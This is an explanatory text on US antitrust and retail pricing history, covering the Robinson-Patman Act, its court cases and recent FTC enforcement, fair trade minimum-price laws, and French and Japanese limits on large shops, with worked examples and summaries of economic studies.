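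Harper thinks A&P made itself a target by campaigning in public, since even some opponents of anti-chain laws then called for action against it. But the Department of Justice was already pursuing other large companies, including General Motors, and might well have sued A&P anyway. The other chains gained just as much from the bill's defeat but didn't face a case on this scale.

The union contracts also outlasted the threat that had led A&P to sign them. In later years, higher wages and restrictive work rules made it harder for A&P to compete with independents and local supermarket chains. Levinson (2013), in *When Creative Destruction Visited the Mom and Pops*, puts more weight on poor management after the Hartford brothers died and the company sold shares to the public. Other chains overtook A&P, and it closed for good in 2015.

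## What did the Robinson-Patman Act do?

Wright Patman won passage of the Robinson-Patman Act in 1936, four years before his chain store tax died in a House subcommittee. The Act, also aimed at the chains, made it illegal, with exceptions, for a seller to charge competing buyers different prices for the same goods. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforced it heavily until about 1970, then almost stopped, and resumed enforcement in December 2024. The Act took some discounts away from large buyers, but evidence on whether shoppers gained or lost is limited. Most people who write about it today want either to revive it or to get rid of it.

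### The wholesalers' draft

The Clayton Act of 1914 had already banned price discrimination that harmed competition. But it exempted price differences based on quantity, so a chain could justify almost any discount by the size of its orders. In 1933 the New Deal introduced industry codes, some of which were meant to stop chains from bypassing wholesalers. The Supreme Court struck down the law behind the codes in May 1935. About two weeks later Patman introduced the Wholesale Grocer's Protection Act, a bill that the wholesalers' trade association had written.

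In *Zombie Antitrust* (2026), Muris uses this history to argue that the Act was meant to protect middlemen, not shoppers. Muris chaired the FTC from 2001 to 2004, is senior counsel at the law firm Sidley, and wrote for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank that opposes reviving the Act. The bill's title and authorship support his account of its origins.

The Roosevelt administration objected to the bill, and its sponsors had to compromise. They added defences for sellers and left some key wording vague. Congress also dropped a sentence that would have expressly allowed manufacturers to charge wholesalers less than retailers. But the wholesalers kept a ban on brokerage payments to buyers, the payments that A&P's buying offices collected.

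### The ban and its defences

The Act's main clause covers goods but not services. It applies when a seller charges two buyers different prices for goods of the same grade and quality, and the difference threatens competition. The Clayton Act had required harm to competition in a whole line of trade. The 1936 Act also counted harm to competition with anyone who received the lower price, so a discount to one chain could meet the test if it hurt the shops around it.

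Morton Salt, which sold table salt at four prices, tested this clause in the Supreme Court in 1948.

| Size of purchase | Price per case |
|---|---|
| Less than a carload | $1.60 |
| A carload | $1.50 |
| 5,000 cases within a year | $1.40 |
| 50,000 cases within a year | $1.35 |

Morton Salt offered its lowest price to any buyer that ordered enough, but only five companies ever qualified, all of them grocery chains, including A&P, Kroger and Safeway. Some of them could sell the salt to shoppers for less than a wholesaler could reasonably charge an independent shop. The Supreme Court ruled against Morton, holding that a discount small buyers could never reach in practice was not really open to them, and that the FTC could infer harm from a large and lasting gap in the prices competing shops paid.

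A seller can defend a lower price by proving that the favoured buyer costs less to serve, but this is hard to prove. In 1962 two Chicago dairies defended their discounts to A&P and another grocery chain by comparing the average cost of serving the chains with that of serving all independents. The Supreme Court rejected the comparison because some large independents might cost as little to serve as a chain shop.

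A seller can also match a rival's lower price for one buyer without offering it to the rest. In 1951 the Supreme Court made this a complete defence, even when the lower price hurts other buyers. In 1965 A&P asked the dairy company Borden to bid for its store-brand milk in Chicago, and Borden's offer would have saved A&P $410,000 a year. A&P already had a better bid from another dairy and told Borden that its offer was not even close, so Borden doubled the saving to $820,000. In 1979 the Court cleared A&P because it found that Borden had tried in good faith to meet a competing offer.

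### The brokerage clause and the rest

The brokerage clause forbids sellers from paying a commission, or giving a discount in its place, to a buyer or an agent the buyer controls. Neither defence applies to this clause, and the FTC does not have to show any harm to competition. After 1936, A&P's buying offices stopped taking commissions and asked suppliers for an equal price cut instead. The FTC treated the price cut as a disguised commission, and a federal appeals court agreed in 1939. A chain that bought without a broker therefore could not receive the saving as a commission or an equivalent discount, even if the saving was real.

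The clause also applied to brokers who competed on price. Henry Broch, who sold apple concentrate for a Canadian producer, cut his commission from 5 percent to 3 so that the producer could meet the price the jam maker J. M. Smucker wanted to pay. The Supreme Court ruled against him in 1960 by five votes to four.

The act also requires a manufacturer that pays one shop for advertising or displays to offer competing shops payments on proportionally equal terms. This answered the independents' complaint about the special allowances chains received. A buyer who knowingly obtains an illegal price breaks the law. Sellers may still choose their customers and cut prices on goods that are spoiling or going out of date.

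### One maker, one chain and the corner shops

Suppose a manufacturer makes a packet of cereal for 60 cents and sells it for $1.00. A chain that buys 1,000 packets a month threatens to switch to another manufacturer unless the price drops to 80 cents. Losing the chain would cost the manufacturer $400 a month in profit, and the discount would cost only $200, so without the Act the manufacturer agrees. Corner shops keep paying $1.00.

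If the Act applies and neither defence is available, a maker that sells the packet to the chain for 80 cents must charge competing corner shops the same price. The maker's best choice then depends on how much the corner shops buy.

| Corner shops' monthly purchases | Cost of charging everyone 80 cents | Cost of losing the chain | Maker's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 packets | $300 | $400 | Cut everyone to 80 cents |
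| 3,000 packets | $800 | $400 | Keep everyone at $1.00 |

In the first case, the corner shop pays 20 cents less and the chain keeps its discount. In the second, the chain loses its discount and the corner shop gains nothing directly. The chain could try another maker, but one that also sells to many small shops has the same reason to refuse. At these prices, the answer changes when the shops together buy as much as the chain.

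The example leaves out some of the maker's choices, such as setting a price between the two or no longer supplying the corner shops. The maker could also legally charge the chain 95 cents if the chain cost 5 cents a packet less to serve. But the example shows why a rule of equal prices can either raise or lower prices overall. The rule makes each discount more expensive to give, so a maker will give it either to everyone or to no one.

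### Enforcement against small firms

The Act was the FTC's main competition law through the 1960s, and the agency brought hundreds of cases under it in the early part of that decade. Over the years, the FTC used the Act against some of the kinds of businesses its supporters meant to help. In 1940 a federal appeals court upheld a brokerage order against Quality Bakers of America, a buying service owned jointly by small bakeries. Later the FTC pursued groups of small car-parts dealers who had pooled their purchases to get the volume discounts that bigger dealers received, and an appeals court upheld an FTC order against one of these groups in 1960.

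These cases show that the Act could punish the joint buying that had helped independents catch up with the chains, but not how often the FTC chose small targets over large ones. Muris argues that the attempt to protect small businesses largely failed.

A critical American Bar Association report in 1969 hastened the end of regular enforcement. The head of the committee that produced the report and its chief staff drafter took over the leadership of the FTC in autumn 1970. Some investigations continued until the mid-1970s, but the agency had lost interest.

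### The Justice Department's report of 1977

The Justice Department spent two years on its *Report on the Robinson-Patman Act* (1977), which remains the longest official criticism of the law. The department argued that the law's supporters had asked whether to protect small firms from large ones, but not whether that protection would hold back better ways of distributing goods.

Critics complained that, in practice, the Act discouraged discounts and gave competitors a reason to talk to each other. A seller could defend a discount by showing that it matched a rival's price, but to do so it had to know that price, and the easiest way to find out was to ask. Plasterboard makers who telephoned each other to check prices offered this excuse when the government prosecuted them for price-fixing, but the Supreme Court rejected it in 1978.

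The department's numbers came from the FTC's chain store inquiry of the 1930s. According to the inquiry, 10 to 20 percent of the chains' price advantage came from cheaper buying, so 80 to 90 percent would have remained even if the Act had eliminated every special price. The 10 to 20 percent range is somewhat low for groceries because it includes drugstores, but the inquiry's grocery figures lead to the same conclusion.

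But the report did not measure what happened to prices after 1936. It combined old data on the chains with forty years of lawyers' and officials' experience, and the department that wrote it had long preferred other antitrust laws. Under President Biden, the department marked the report as outdated but did not publish a new analysis to replace it.

### What share prices recorded

Ross's *Winners and Losers Under the Robinson-Patman Act* (1984) used share prices to find out whom investors expected the law to help. This method, an event study, compares the change in a company's share price with the change that the whole market's movement would predict. If the market rises by 1 percent on the day of some news and a chain's shares fall by 2 percent, the chain's abnormal return is minus 3 points. Ross studied how the Act's passage and later enforcement affected the shares of retailers and their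 suppliers, and found negative abnormal returns for grocery chains.

Investors therefore thought the Act would cost the chains money. That fits both the hopes of its supporters, who wanted the chains to lose their discounts, and the fears of its critics. Corner shops had no traded shares, so the method could not show whether they gained, and it does not measure what shoppers paid.

The economist Morris Adelman found in his study of A&P that the company's suppliers were better off after the Act passed. Together with Ross's result, this suggests that the chains paid more, as in the second row of the cereal example. The two results don't show whether corner shops also paid less.

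### Private lawsuits after 1980

Shops and dealers can sue under the Act themselves, so the law did not lapse entirely when the FTC lost interest. *The End of the Robinson-Patman Act?* (Luchs, Geylani, Dukes and Srinivasan, 2010) examined court cases under the Act from 1982 to 2010. Plaintiffs won more than one case in three before 1993, but fewer than one in twenty between 2006 and 2010.

The turning points coincide with two Supreme Court decisions. In 1993 the Court required a company complaining of a rival's discriminatory prices to show that the prices were below cost and that the rival could later recover its losses. In 2006 it ruled against a truck dealer who had received smaller price concessions than other Volvo dealers, because the dealer had not shown that it competed with them for the same customers. The plaintiffs' success rate covers only cases that reached a decision, so it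 misses suits that were settled and those that plaintiffs were too discouraged to file. Still, a drop this large means that a manufacturer faced much less legal risk in giving a chain a special price in 2010 than in 1990.

### The case for reviving the Act

Supporters of the Act argue that a chain can demand a discount far greater than any saving from its large orders, because the maker cannot risk losing its business. They say the maker then recovers the money by charging small shops more, so those shops lose customers and close, and shoppers end up with fewer choices and eventually higher prices. The law professor Zephyr Teachout argued in the *New York Times* in July 2025 that enforcing the Act would bring down grocery prices in New York, and that the city would then not need the public grocery stores that Zohran Mamdani, now its mayor, had proposed.

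The second claim, from the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, is that independent grocers held their ground until enforcement ended in the early 1980s.

The last claim is that the rule of law requires enforcement. Congress passed the Act and has never repealed it, so officials who ignore it put their own judgement in place of the legislature's. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, made this argument when the agency went back to court in 2024. Mark Meador, now a Republican commissioner, had earlier called the failure to enforce the Act lawless.

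The dates are a problem for the historical claim, which is the easiest to check. The FTC began its retreat in about 1970, but independents kept more than half of grocery sales for another decade. A supporter could answer that the law weakened in stages, since private plaintiffs were still winning a third of their cases until 1993, but the decline of independents from the early 1980s doesn't match any one stage. Chains also grew in those years for reasons unrelated to the Act, such as suburban roads and lenient merger policy.

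### The critics' reply

Kobayashi and Muris argue in *Stop Making Sense* (2026) that it is incoherent to claim that small shops pay for the chains' discounts. Bruce Kobayashi was the FTC's chief economist from 2018 to 2019, and the essay accompanies Muris's longer report for the same think tank. Kobayashi and Muris reason that if a manufacturer could earn more by charging the corner shop a higher price, it would already have done so, whatever it charged the chain. If the shop and the chain compete, the chain's discount should even lower the price the shop pays. The chain passes on part of its discount and takes some of the shop's customers, so the manufacturer does best by charging the weakened shop a little less.

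This refutes the simple version of the argument but not a more careful one, which economists call the waterbed effect because pushing down on one side raises the other. Suppose a corner shop buys 1,000 packets a month and could get them from another supplier for 90 cents each, but switching would cost it an extra $50 a month. It will pay the maker up to 95 cents before it switches. If the chain's low prices take half of the shop's customers, the $50 is spread over 500 packets, and the shop will pay up to $1.00. The maker can now charge it more because it has become smaller. Roman Inderst and Tommaso Valletti developed a model of this kind in 2011. Kobayashi and Muris accept that such models are consistent, but point out that the results change with the assumptions and that most of the models leave out competition between makers.

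They also argue that discounts can lower prices for shoppers by removing a double markup. Suppose a product costs $20 per unit to make, and a shop sells 100 units minus one for each dollar of its price. One company that made and sold the product would charge $60, sell 40 units and earn $1,600. If two separate companies each add a margin, the maker charges the shop $60, the shop charges customers $80, and only 20 units sell. The maker earns $800 and the shop $400, together a quarter less than the single company would, and customers pay $20 more per unit.

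A volume discount can solve this. If the maker offers a price of $45 to any shop that takes at least 40 units, the shop has to charge $60 to sell them all. The shop then earns $600 and the maker earns $1,000, both more than before, and the customer gets the lower price. A shop that can't sell 40 units misses the discount, and the Act can make that kind of price difference illegal. The economists Daniel O'Brien and Greg Shaffer found in 1994 that when a rule forces a maker to charge every shop the same price per unit, the maker tends to set that price higher and shoppers pay more.

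Kobayashi and Muris object that the models that support the Act compare free pricing with strictly uniform prices, although the Act allows price differences that a seller can justify. The objection is fair, but it applies just as much to O'Brien and Shaffer's result, which Kobayashi and Muris rely on.

### Two studies of liquor

Garrett Hagemann (2018) estimated what a rule of this kind would do in liquor sales, where the revival began. He modeled New York's liquor market using data on prices and purchases, and simulated a ban on quantity discounts. In the simulation, total welfare, the combined gains of sellers and buyers, fell by 13 percent on average. Small shops paid less for their stock, but the largest shops paid more and passed the increase on, so the average shelf price rose.

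Aslihan Asil (2024) used shelf prices from March 2024 to compare states that have their own versions of the Robinson-Patman Act with states that don't regulate wholesale prices. In the states with a law, chains' prices were higher and independents' prices were lower. Cities in those states also had more liquor shops per person. For the simulation, Asil used figures of eight shops per 55,000 people in states with a law and five in states without one, and estimated that discriminatory pricing costs consumers $4.91 a person each year, or $529 million in total. The FTC's Democratic majority cited the study when it sued in 2024.

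The two studies find the same direction of change in costs for each kind of shop, but they differ on the total. Hagemann kept the number of shops fixed, so his result leaves out the harm from closures, which the Act's supporters fear most. Asil counted the shops but compared different states at one moment. States that already had many independent liquor shops may have passed such laws because those shops had political influence, in which case the laws did not cause the high number of shops.

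Kobayashi and Muris add that a law's effect on the average price depends on where people shop. Suppose a bottle costs $20 at chains and $25 at independents without a law, and $21 and $23 with one. If shoppers bought half their bottles at each, the law would lower the average from $22.50 to $22.00. But chains attract more customers when their prices are lower. If chains sold 70 percent of bottles in the state without the law and half in the state with it, the law would raise the average from $21.50 to $22.00. Asil used the same chain and independent shares for states with and without the law. The simulation also assumed that every shopper finds an independent more convenient, which is probably not true of someone who wants to buy wine with the groceries. The estimated gain disappeared if independents had at least half as much bargaining power as chains.

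Asil's study is more relevant to the question the Act's supporters ask, and Hagemann's is more useful for understanding the first year or two of a ban. Neither provides strong enough evidence to decide whether the country should bring the law back.

### The return to court

In December 2024 the FTC sued Southern Glazer's, the largest distributor of wine and spirits in the United States. It alleged that since at least 2018 the company had charged independent shops much more than chains such as Total Wine, Costco and Kroger for identical bottles, sometimes when the stores were only a few blocks apart. It also alleged that the company often had not told the independents about the large discounts. The commissioners voted three to two to sue, with both Republicans opposed. The company denied breaking the law.

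A second suit, in January 2025, accused PepsiCo of giving one large retailer promotional payments that it did not give competing shops. The FTC's new Republican majority dropped the case in May 2025, after the change of president, by three votes to none. The American Economic Liberties Project's *FTC Abandons Price Discrimination Case Against PepsiCo* (2025), a statement from a group that campaigns for stronger antitrust enforcement, called this a win for monopolists. Muris thinks the Biden appointees rushed the case and that even some of the staff who investigated it had doubts.

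A federal judge refused to dismiss the liquor case in April 2025, according to the business news site PYMNTS, and the two sides announced a settlement on 2 October 2026. It covers sales to the five largest chain retailers in 26 states, as Durbin (2026) reported in *FTC settles with Southern Glazer's* for the Associated Press. The suit had named 33 states, but the investigation found no discrimination in seven of them. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, had voted against the suit, and he said he still believed the company could have justified most of the price differences by its costs.

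Shanken News Daily's *Southern Glazer's, FTC Settlement Terms Announced* (2026) describes a settlement that needed a judge's approval. For six years, an independent monitor will compare what a chain and a nearby independent retailer paid for the same product at about the same time. A price gap violates the order if it exceeds a limit based on the company's operating costs in that state, or if repeated gaps total more than $5,000 over 12 months. The company can remedy a violation by paying the independent retailer one and a half times the total difference.

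Suppose a chain pays $20 for a bottle and a nearby shop pays $24 and buys 2,000 bottles a year. The difference comes to $8,000, and the company would owe the shop one and a half times that, $12,000, or $6 a bottle. The shop would end up paying $18, less than the chain. The company therefore has a good reason to close the gap, but it can raise the chain's price as easily as cut the shop's. The company admitted no wrongdoing and said it expected no material change in its prices.

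The National Community Pharmacists Association, which represents independent pharmacists, welcomed the settlement but said more needed to be done. Its *FTC settlement revives key competition law, but there's more to be done* (2026) calls the suit the first under the Act in nearly 25 years. Within a week, the FTC had also used the Act to change an agreement between the T-shirt maker Gildan and S&S, a large wholesale distributor. The agency gave no further terms in *FTC Secures Fair Pricing Protections in Action Against Major Wholesale T-Shirt Distributors* (2026).

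### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Researchers could test the claims that critics and supporters disagree about. Kobayashi and Muris suggest following liquor shops over many years as chains open near them, and comparing what happens to independents and prices in states with and without their own price discrimination laws. The results would support the law's defenders if independents survived a chain's arrival more often where a law protected them, and average prices stayed the same or fell.

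The Southern Glazer's settlement offers another chance to study the law's effects. In each covered state, some independent stores are near one of the five chains and others are not. A researcher could compare the prices that the two groups pay the distributor before and after October 2026. If prices fell more for the independents near a chain and the chains' prices held steady, the order would have worked as its supporters hope. If the chains' prices rose and the independents' prices didn't change, the order would have made prices more equal at shoppers' expense. Either way, the researcher would need to follow shelf prices and store closures for several years, because the supporters' main prediction is that the order will save shops that would otherwise have closed.

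The seven states that the FTC dropped would make a poor comparison, because the FTC found no discrimination there to correct. A study would need access to the shops' invoices or to the detailed records that the company will send the monitor twice a year. If the company is right that its prices will barely change, the order will not test either side's theory.

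## What did minimum-price laws do to prices and small shops?

While the Robinson-Patman Act limited what manufacturers could charge different shops, minimum-price laws limited how little shops could charge customers. These laws raised the prices of the branded goods they covered by about a fifth where shops would otherwise have competed, but they covered only a small part of retail trade. The evidence that they protected small shops is weak. Most of the evidence suggests the opposite, although it cannot show that the laws did harm.

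### The codes of 1933 to 1935

The National Recovery Administration (NRA) supervised codes of conduct that trade associations helped write for their industries. Phillips Sawyer (2016), in *California Fair Trade*, describes how the retail code banned selling below cost and using loss leaders, the cheap items that draw customers into a shop. From March 1934 it also banned selling an item for less than the manufacturer's wholesale list price when bought by the dozen. For example, if a dozen was listed at $8.04, or 67 cents each, a chain that bought the item by the thousand for 55 cents each still could not sell it for less than 67 cents.

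Druggists wanted more than this, because a floor at wholesale cost left a small shop no profit. The codes also did nothing to stop new shops from opening. They lasted less than two years and coincided with the recovery from the worst of the Depression, so comparing prices before and after would not isolate their effect.

### Fair trade laws

California had already adopted a stronger method in 1931, when its legislature passed the country's first fair trade law. Edna Gleason, who owned three drugstores in Stockton, led the state's druggists against "pineboards", outlets that sold branded toiletries at cut rates but filled no prescriptions. She was less concerned with chains, many of which joined her side. Before the law passed, she and W. Bruce Philip, a pharmacist and lawyer, collected prices and complaints from more than 1,200 druggists.

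California's law let the maker of a branded product sign a contract with a shop that fixed the retail price. At first it bound only shops that signed, so a cut-rate drugstore could refuse. In 1933 the state added a non-signer clause. If a face cream maker signed a contract with one Fresno druggist at $1.00 a jar, every shop in California that knew of the price had to charge it. Any competitor harmed by a price cutter could sue.

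Other states copied the law so hastily that most of them reproduced its misprints. By 1937, 42 states had such a law, according to *Resale Price Maintenance* (Overstreet, 1983), a staff report for the Federal Trade Commission. In *Old Dearborn Distributing Co. v. Seagram-Distillers Corp.* (1936), the Supreme Court upheld the Illinois law, including its application to shops that had not signed a pricing contract. The Court reasoned that the law protected the goodwill of a manufacturer's brand, although retailers had done most of the campaigning for these laws.

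Federal antitrust law still banned such contracts in trade between states, and most branded goods crossed state lines. The Miller-Tydings Act of 1937, which Congress attached to a spending bill for the District of Columbia, exempted the contracts wherever state law allowed them. In 1951 the Supreme Court ruled that the exemption did not cover shops that had refused to sign, and Congress restored the non-signer clause with the McGuire Act of 1952. Every state except Alaska, Missouri, Texas and Vermont had a fair trade law at some point.

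The laws then weakened. State courts struck down many non-signer clauses, and between 1956 and 1958 Westinghouse, Eastman Kodak and General Electric stopped fixing retail prices. At the start of 1975, 36 states still had a minimum-price law, and 15 of them repealed it that year. President Gerald Ford signed the federal repeal on 12 December 1975, and it took effect 90 days later.

### What happened to prices

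In 1956 the Justice Department checked the prices of 132 fast-selling items, such as medicines, toiletries, cameras and pens, in eight cities without fair trade. Bicks (1959), in *Retail Price Maintenance Laws and the Consumer*, presented the results to Congress for the department, which opposed a bill for a national fair trade law.

| City | Items selling below the fair trade price | Average saving on those items |
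|---|---|---|
| Washington, DC | 121 | 32% |
| Kansas City | 73 | 31% |
| St. Louis | 78 | 30% |
| Houston | 76 | 26% |
| Dallas | 99 | 24% |
| El Paso | 78 | 23% |
| Rutland, Vermont | 80 | 17% |
| Burlington, Vermont | 13 | 7% |

On average, 119 of the items were available in each city, and buying all of them would have cost 19 percent less than the fair trade price. But even where no law set minimum prices, shops didn't always compete on price. About a third of the items sold at the full fair trade price, and in Burlington nearly all of them did.

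The survey compared prices in these cities with the official fair trade price, not with what shops in other states actually charged. Some of those shops were quietly ignoring the law, so the survey probably overstates the difference. A comparison of two cities in the same metropolitan area avoids this problem. *The Economic Impact of Repealing Fair Trade Laws* (Shepard, 1977) cites a 1949 magazine article reporting that 54 drugstore items cost 16.2 percent less in St. Louis, Missouri, than in East St. Louis, Illinois, where fair trade applied. St. Louis was much larger and had more competing shops, which may explain part of the gap.

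Estimates of the total cost to consumers varied widely. The Senate Judiciary Committee's report on the repeal bill, preserved in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *12/12/75 HR6971 Consumer Goods Pricing Act of 1975* (1975), cited $1.2 billion a year from 1969, or $2.1 billion after inflation. The House committee's report cited $3 billion from the Library of Congress and $6.5 billion from University of California economist Lawrence Shepard.

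The estimates differ largely because nobody knew how much of retail trade was under fair trade. Overstreet puts it at 4 to 10 percent of sales. If those goods had been 19 percent cheaper, a family that spent $1,000 in shops would have saved between $7.60 and $19.

To see what happened after repeal, Shepard later followed 153 products at 62 shops in Sacramento from December 1975 to December 1976 (*The Economic Effects of Repealing Fair Trade Laws*, 1978). Toiletry prices in the sample fell by 1.4 percent while the national index for toiletries rose by 5.4 percent. Television prices fell by 11.6 percent while their index hardly moved, although that result rests on 28 prices. Dinnerware prices rose faster than their index. He put the national saving at $1 billion to $2 billion, far below his earlier estimate.

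Shops that called themselves discounters made the price cuts, and their prices ended up about 12 percentage points below those of other shops. Chains as a group priced no lower than independents, and they raised the prices of toiletries, clothing and dinnerware more than independents did. Two-thirds of the managers said they had not changed their pricing. The sample is small and comes from one city, but the results do not fit the fear that chains would use repeal to drive out independents.

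### What happened to small shops

The Senate report challenged the claim that fair trade protected family shops, using data on 1972 business failures that the Library of Congress had compiled from the records of the credit agency Dun and Bradstreet.

| States | Failures per 10,000 firms |
|---|---|
| Fair trade law that bound non-signers | 35.9 |
| Fair trade law that bound only signers | 32.2 |
| No fair trade law | 23.3 |

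Firms failed about 54 percent more often in states with the strictest laws than in states with none. The report also found that the number of small shops grew 32 percent faster between 1956 and 1972 in states without fair trade laws. For example, if the number grew by 10 percent in states with these laws, it grew by 13.2 percent in states without them.

These figures make it hard to believe that the laws strongly protected small shops. But they do not show that the laws caused failures, because the two groups of states differed in other ways. The strictest laws were in states such as New York, New Jersey, Ohio and Illinois, while the states without a law included Texas and Nevada, where a growing population supported new shops. The failure figures also covered all kinds of firms, and only about half of those that failed were retailers.

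The growth figures have two more problems. The committee counted a state that repealed its law partway through the period as a state without one, so some of the growth it credited to free pricing happened under fair trade. The laws were also weakening in those years. If they had kept extra shops open in the 1940s, those shops would have closed as the laws weakened, and growth in fair trade states would have looked slow because the laws had earlier protected small shops.

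What happened after repeal is the best reason for doubting that the laws caused the failures. In 1975 fair trade states had 5.11 business failures per 100,000 people and other states had 2.78, by Shepard's count. In 1976 the figures were 4.44 and 2.26. The gap barely narrowed, which suggests that most of it came from lasting differences between the states. One year is a short test, however, and repeal may have closed some shops at first. Failures rose by an average of 3.4 percent in the fair trade states in 1976 and fell by 7.6 percent in the others. (The average rate could still fall in the first group because states with many failures improved the most.)

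Evidence from Britain doesn't depend on comparing U.S. states that differ in other ways. Britain ended most price maintenance in 1965, and a study published in 1969 found that small retailers had not been driven out and that predatory price cutting was rare. In Sacramento, nearly half of the managers said that small shops nearby had lost sales or profits after the repeal of fair trade. Yet at least 60 percent did not want it back, including many managers of small independents who said that repeal had hurt them.

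### How a guaranteed margin defeats its purpose

A fixed price protects a shop's margin on each sale but not its number of sales. Suppose a town buys 40,000 packets of a product a year, and a shop needs to earn $2,000 a year on it to stay open. At a margin of 20 cents a packet, the town's shops earn $8,000, enough for four of them. If the law raises the margin to 30 cents and people buy as much as before, the shops earn $12,000, which attracts two more. Each shop now sells about 6,700 packets instead of 10,000 and still earns $2,000. Customers pay $4,000 more a year, which supports the two new shops and leaves the original owners no better off.

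Owners gain until new shops open, and having more shops in town may suit people who value a short walk. But owners could not count on lasting security, because fair trade laws did not limit who could open a shop, and outside the drug and liquor trades hardly any other American rule did. A fixed price could also hurt newcomers, since a low price is the easiest way for an unknown shop to win its first customers.

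The fixed price also helped the discounters it was supposed to stop. Bicks pointed out that it gave them a nationally advertised price to undercut, so any customer could see the saving. A druggist who kept to the fixed price of $1.00 could not match a discounter who charged 75 cents. The druggist could sue, or ask the maker to, but some makers publicly supported fair trade while letting discounters sell their goods in volume.

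The law held up the price of national brands, the small shop's main stock, but large shops could legally undercut them by selling their own brands. Macy's charged 89 cents for 100 buffered aspirin when a comparable national brand cost $1.23, and $7.99 for vitamins that cost $13.95 under a national brand. A corner druggist could not afford to create a brand and could not legally cut the price of the national one. Bicks thought the law's effect on competition with department stores was harder to judge than its effect on discount houses, and he gave only a few prices.

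### Did the margin pay for advice?

The strongest defence of fair trade is that low prices can destroy a service that customers want. A customer spends ten minutes asking a druggist which cough medicine to buy, then buys the bottle at a pineboard for 20 cents less. Economists call this free riding. If enough people do it, the druggist stops giving advice that helped both the customers and the maker. When every shop has to charge the same price, the customer has no reason to leave.

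Makers of stereos, bicycles and mattresses used a similar argument against repeal in 1975. The Senate report answered that a maker could write service into its contracts and choose its dealers carefully. That works better for repairs, which are easy to check, than for advice, because a maker can't tell whether a shop assistant spent ten minutes with a customer.

Druggists are a good test because they gave advice and the pineboards did not. Gleason advised customers, delivered goods and helped people who could not pay. But her campaign sought to control the prices of branded medicines and toiletries. Preparing prescriptions took the most skill, but druggists already charged similar prices for it. A higher margin on cough medicine might have paid for advice about it, but a higher margin on soap made customers who needed no advice pay for those who did.

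The pattern of support is also evidence against the service argument as the main motive. If manufacturers had needed fixed prices to get their goods explained, many would have asked for the laws. Some did, including the maker of Lysol, but fewer than 1 percent of American manufacturers used fair trade contracts in any one year, according to Overstreet. The Arkansas Supreme Court credited the druggists' association with winning the federal act and most of the state laws. Price fixing was most common in trades with well-organised dealers, as the Cato Institute's *Why Dr. Miles Was Right* also notes.

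The service argument may still hold in some trades. *The Competitive Effects of Resale Price Maintenance* tests the rival theories and concludes that firms have used fixed prices both to support cartels and to improve distribution. *Resale Price Maintenance and Distributional Efficiency* (Overstreet and Fisher, 1985) argues that both camps overstated their cases on thin evidence.

Evidence from the year after repeal gives some support to the idea that margins paid for selling effort. Newspaper advertising by retailers grew by 5.5 percent in cities that had been under fair trade and by 12.5 percent elsewhere. Retail employment also grew more slowly in the former fair trade states, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Neither measure covers the advice shops gave customers. In Sacramento, specialist shops ended the year charging about 11 points more for toiletries than shops that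 sold many kinds of goods, so some customers still paid more when they had a cheaper choice.

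## Have later laws of the same kind protected small firms and their workers?

No severe chain tax took effect, so the 1930s laws provide no evidence of what a strong, lasting restriction does. Later restrictions on large shops and on firms with many branches were in force for years or decades, and economists have measured the effects of several more carefully. Some kept small firms in business but usually hurt shoppers, job seekers or borrowers. Limits on shop size helped small firms least, partly because large companies could open small shops too.

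### France's zoning boards

In December 1973 the French parliament passed the Loi Royer to protect small shopkeepers from the "unruly growth of new forms of distribution". From 1974, anyone opening a shop larger than 1,500 square metres (1,000 in smaller towns) needed approval from a board in their département, one of the 95 districts of mainland France and Corsica. Nine of each board's 20 voting members represented shopkeepers and craftsmen, two represented consumers, and nine were local politicians, who usually had the deciding votes. Between 1975 and 1998 the boards approved about 40 percent of the floor space that firms applied to build.

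Bertrand and Kramarz, in *Does Entry Regulation Hinder Job Creation?*, used the records of about 16,000 applications to compare départements where boards approved more space with those where they approved less. They allowed four years for each shop to open. An extra 10 percent of approved floor space was associated with about 0.8 percent more retail jobs. They found no such link for hotels and restaurants, which also employed many low-paid workers but did not need the boards' approval.

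The boards might have approved more shops where they expected trade to grow. Bertrand and Kramarz therefore used election results. Shopkeepers mostly voted for the main right-wing parties, and boards approved less space in areas where those parties were stronger than in areas where the Socialists were stronger. When they counted only the differences in approvals that past voting predicted, the estimated effect on jobs rose to between 1.0 and 1.3 percent. This method would mislead if local politics affected retail jobs in some other way, but French local politicians controlled few other economic policies.

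Nobody knows how many shops would have opened without the law, so any estimate of the total jobs lost depends on what one assumes. The estimates below use the rule of thumb that 10 percent more approved space means 1 percent more jobs.

| Assumption about a more open system | Extra approved space | Extra jobs |
|---|---|---|
| One more food shop in each of about 700 towns with unmet applications | 30% | 3% of food retail jobs |
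| A strict département approves 50% of applications instead of 30% | 67% | 7% of retail jobs |
| Every shop that applied opens | 150% | 15% of retail jobs |

Even the last figure is not a firm upper limit, because some firms may never have applied to a board they expected to refuse them. Applying could also be expensive, because towns in the 1980s often "encouraged" developers to pay for a road or a swimming pool.

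Shoppers paid a little more under the stricter boards. Food prices were about 0.17 percent lower for every 10 percent increase in approved space, although the price data cover only 1994 to 1998. The law also protected existing large shops. The biggest chains held a larger share of approved food space where boards were strict, and a food chain was about 5 percent less likely to win approval in a town that already had a rival's approved shop.

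The law protected small shops to some degree, but the size of the effect is uncertain. On average, 54 percent of retail workers had jobs in shops with fewer than ten staff. By the election method, 10 percent more approved space cut that share by about 1.4 percentage points. The simpler comparison put the fall at only about 0.1 points, which could be chance. The law only slowed the growth of large shops. Supermarkets and megastores together had under 13 percent of the market in 1970 and about 61 percent in 1997.

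### Japan's Large-Scale Retail Store Law

Japan controlled the opening of department stores from 1937 to 1947 and again from 1956. In 1974 the Large-Scale Retail Store Law extended the controls to other big shops, and it later covered any with at least 500 square metres of floor space. The trade ministry acted on the advice of a local committee that included existing merchants (Shimotsu 2014, *The Effect of Large-Scale Retailers on Price Level*). The committee could ask a newcomer to build a smaller shop, close earlier or open on fewer days. Japan loosened the law in the 1990s, after trade talks with the United States, and repealed it in 2000.

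Shimotsu compared prices in 158 cities at four dates between 1977 and 1992. Where large shops' share of all retail floor space rose by 10 percentage points, prices fell by about 0.3 to 1.3 percent compared with other cities. Some of the estimates could be due to chance, and the data leave out large shops that had closed by 1992. The economists Abe and Kawaguchi used supermarket scanner records from 2000 to 2007 to study what happened when a new supermarket opened after the law's repeal. Nearby shops cut their prices for curry paste, bottled tea and instant noodles by 0.4 to 3.1 percent, but hardly changed the price of detergent.

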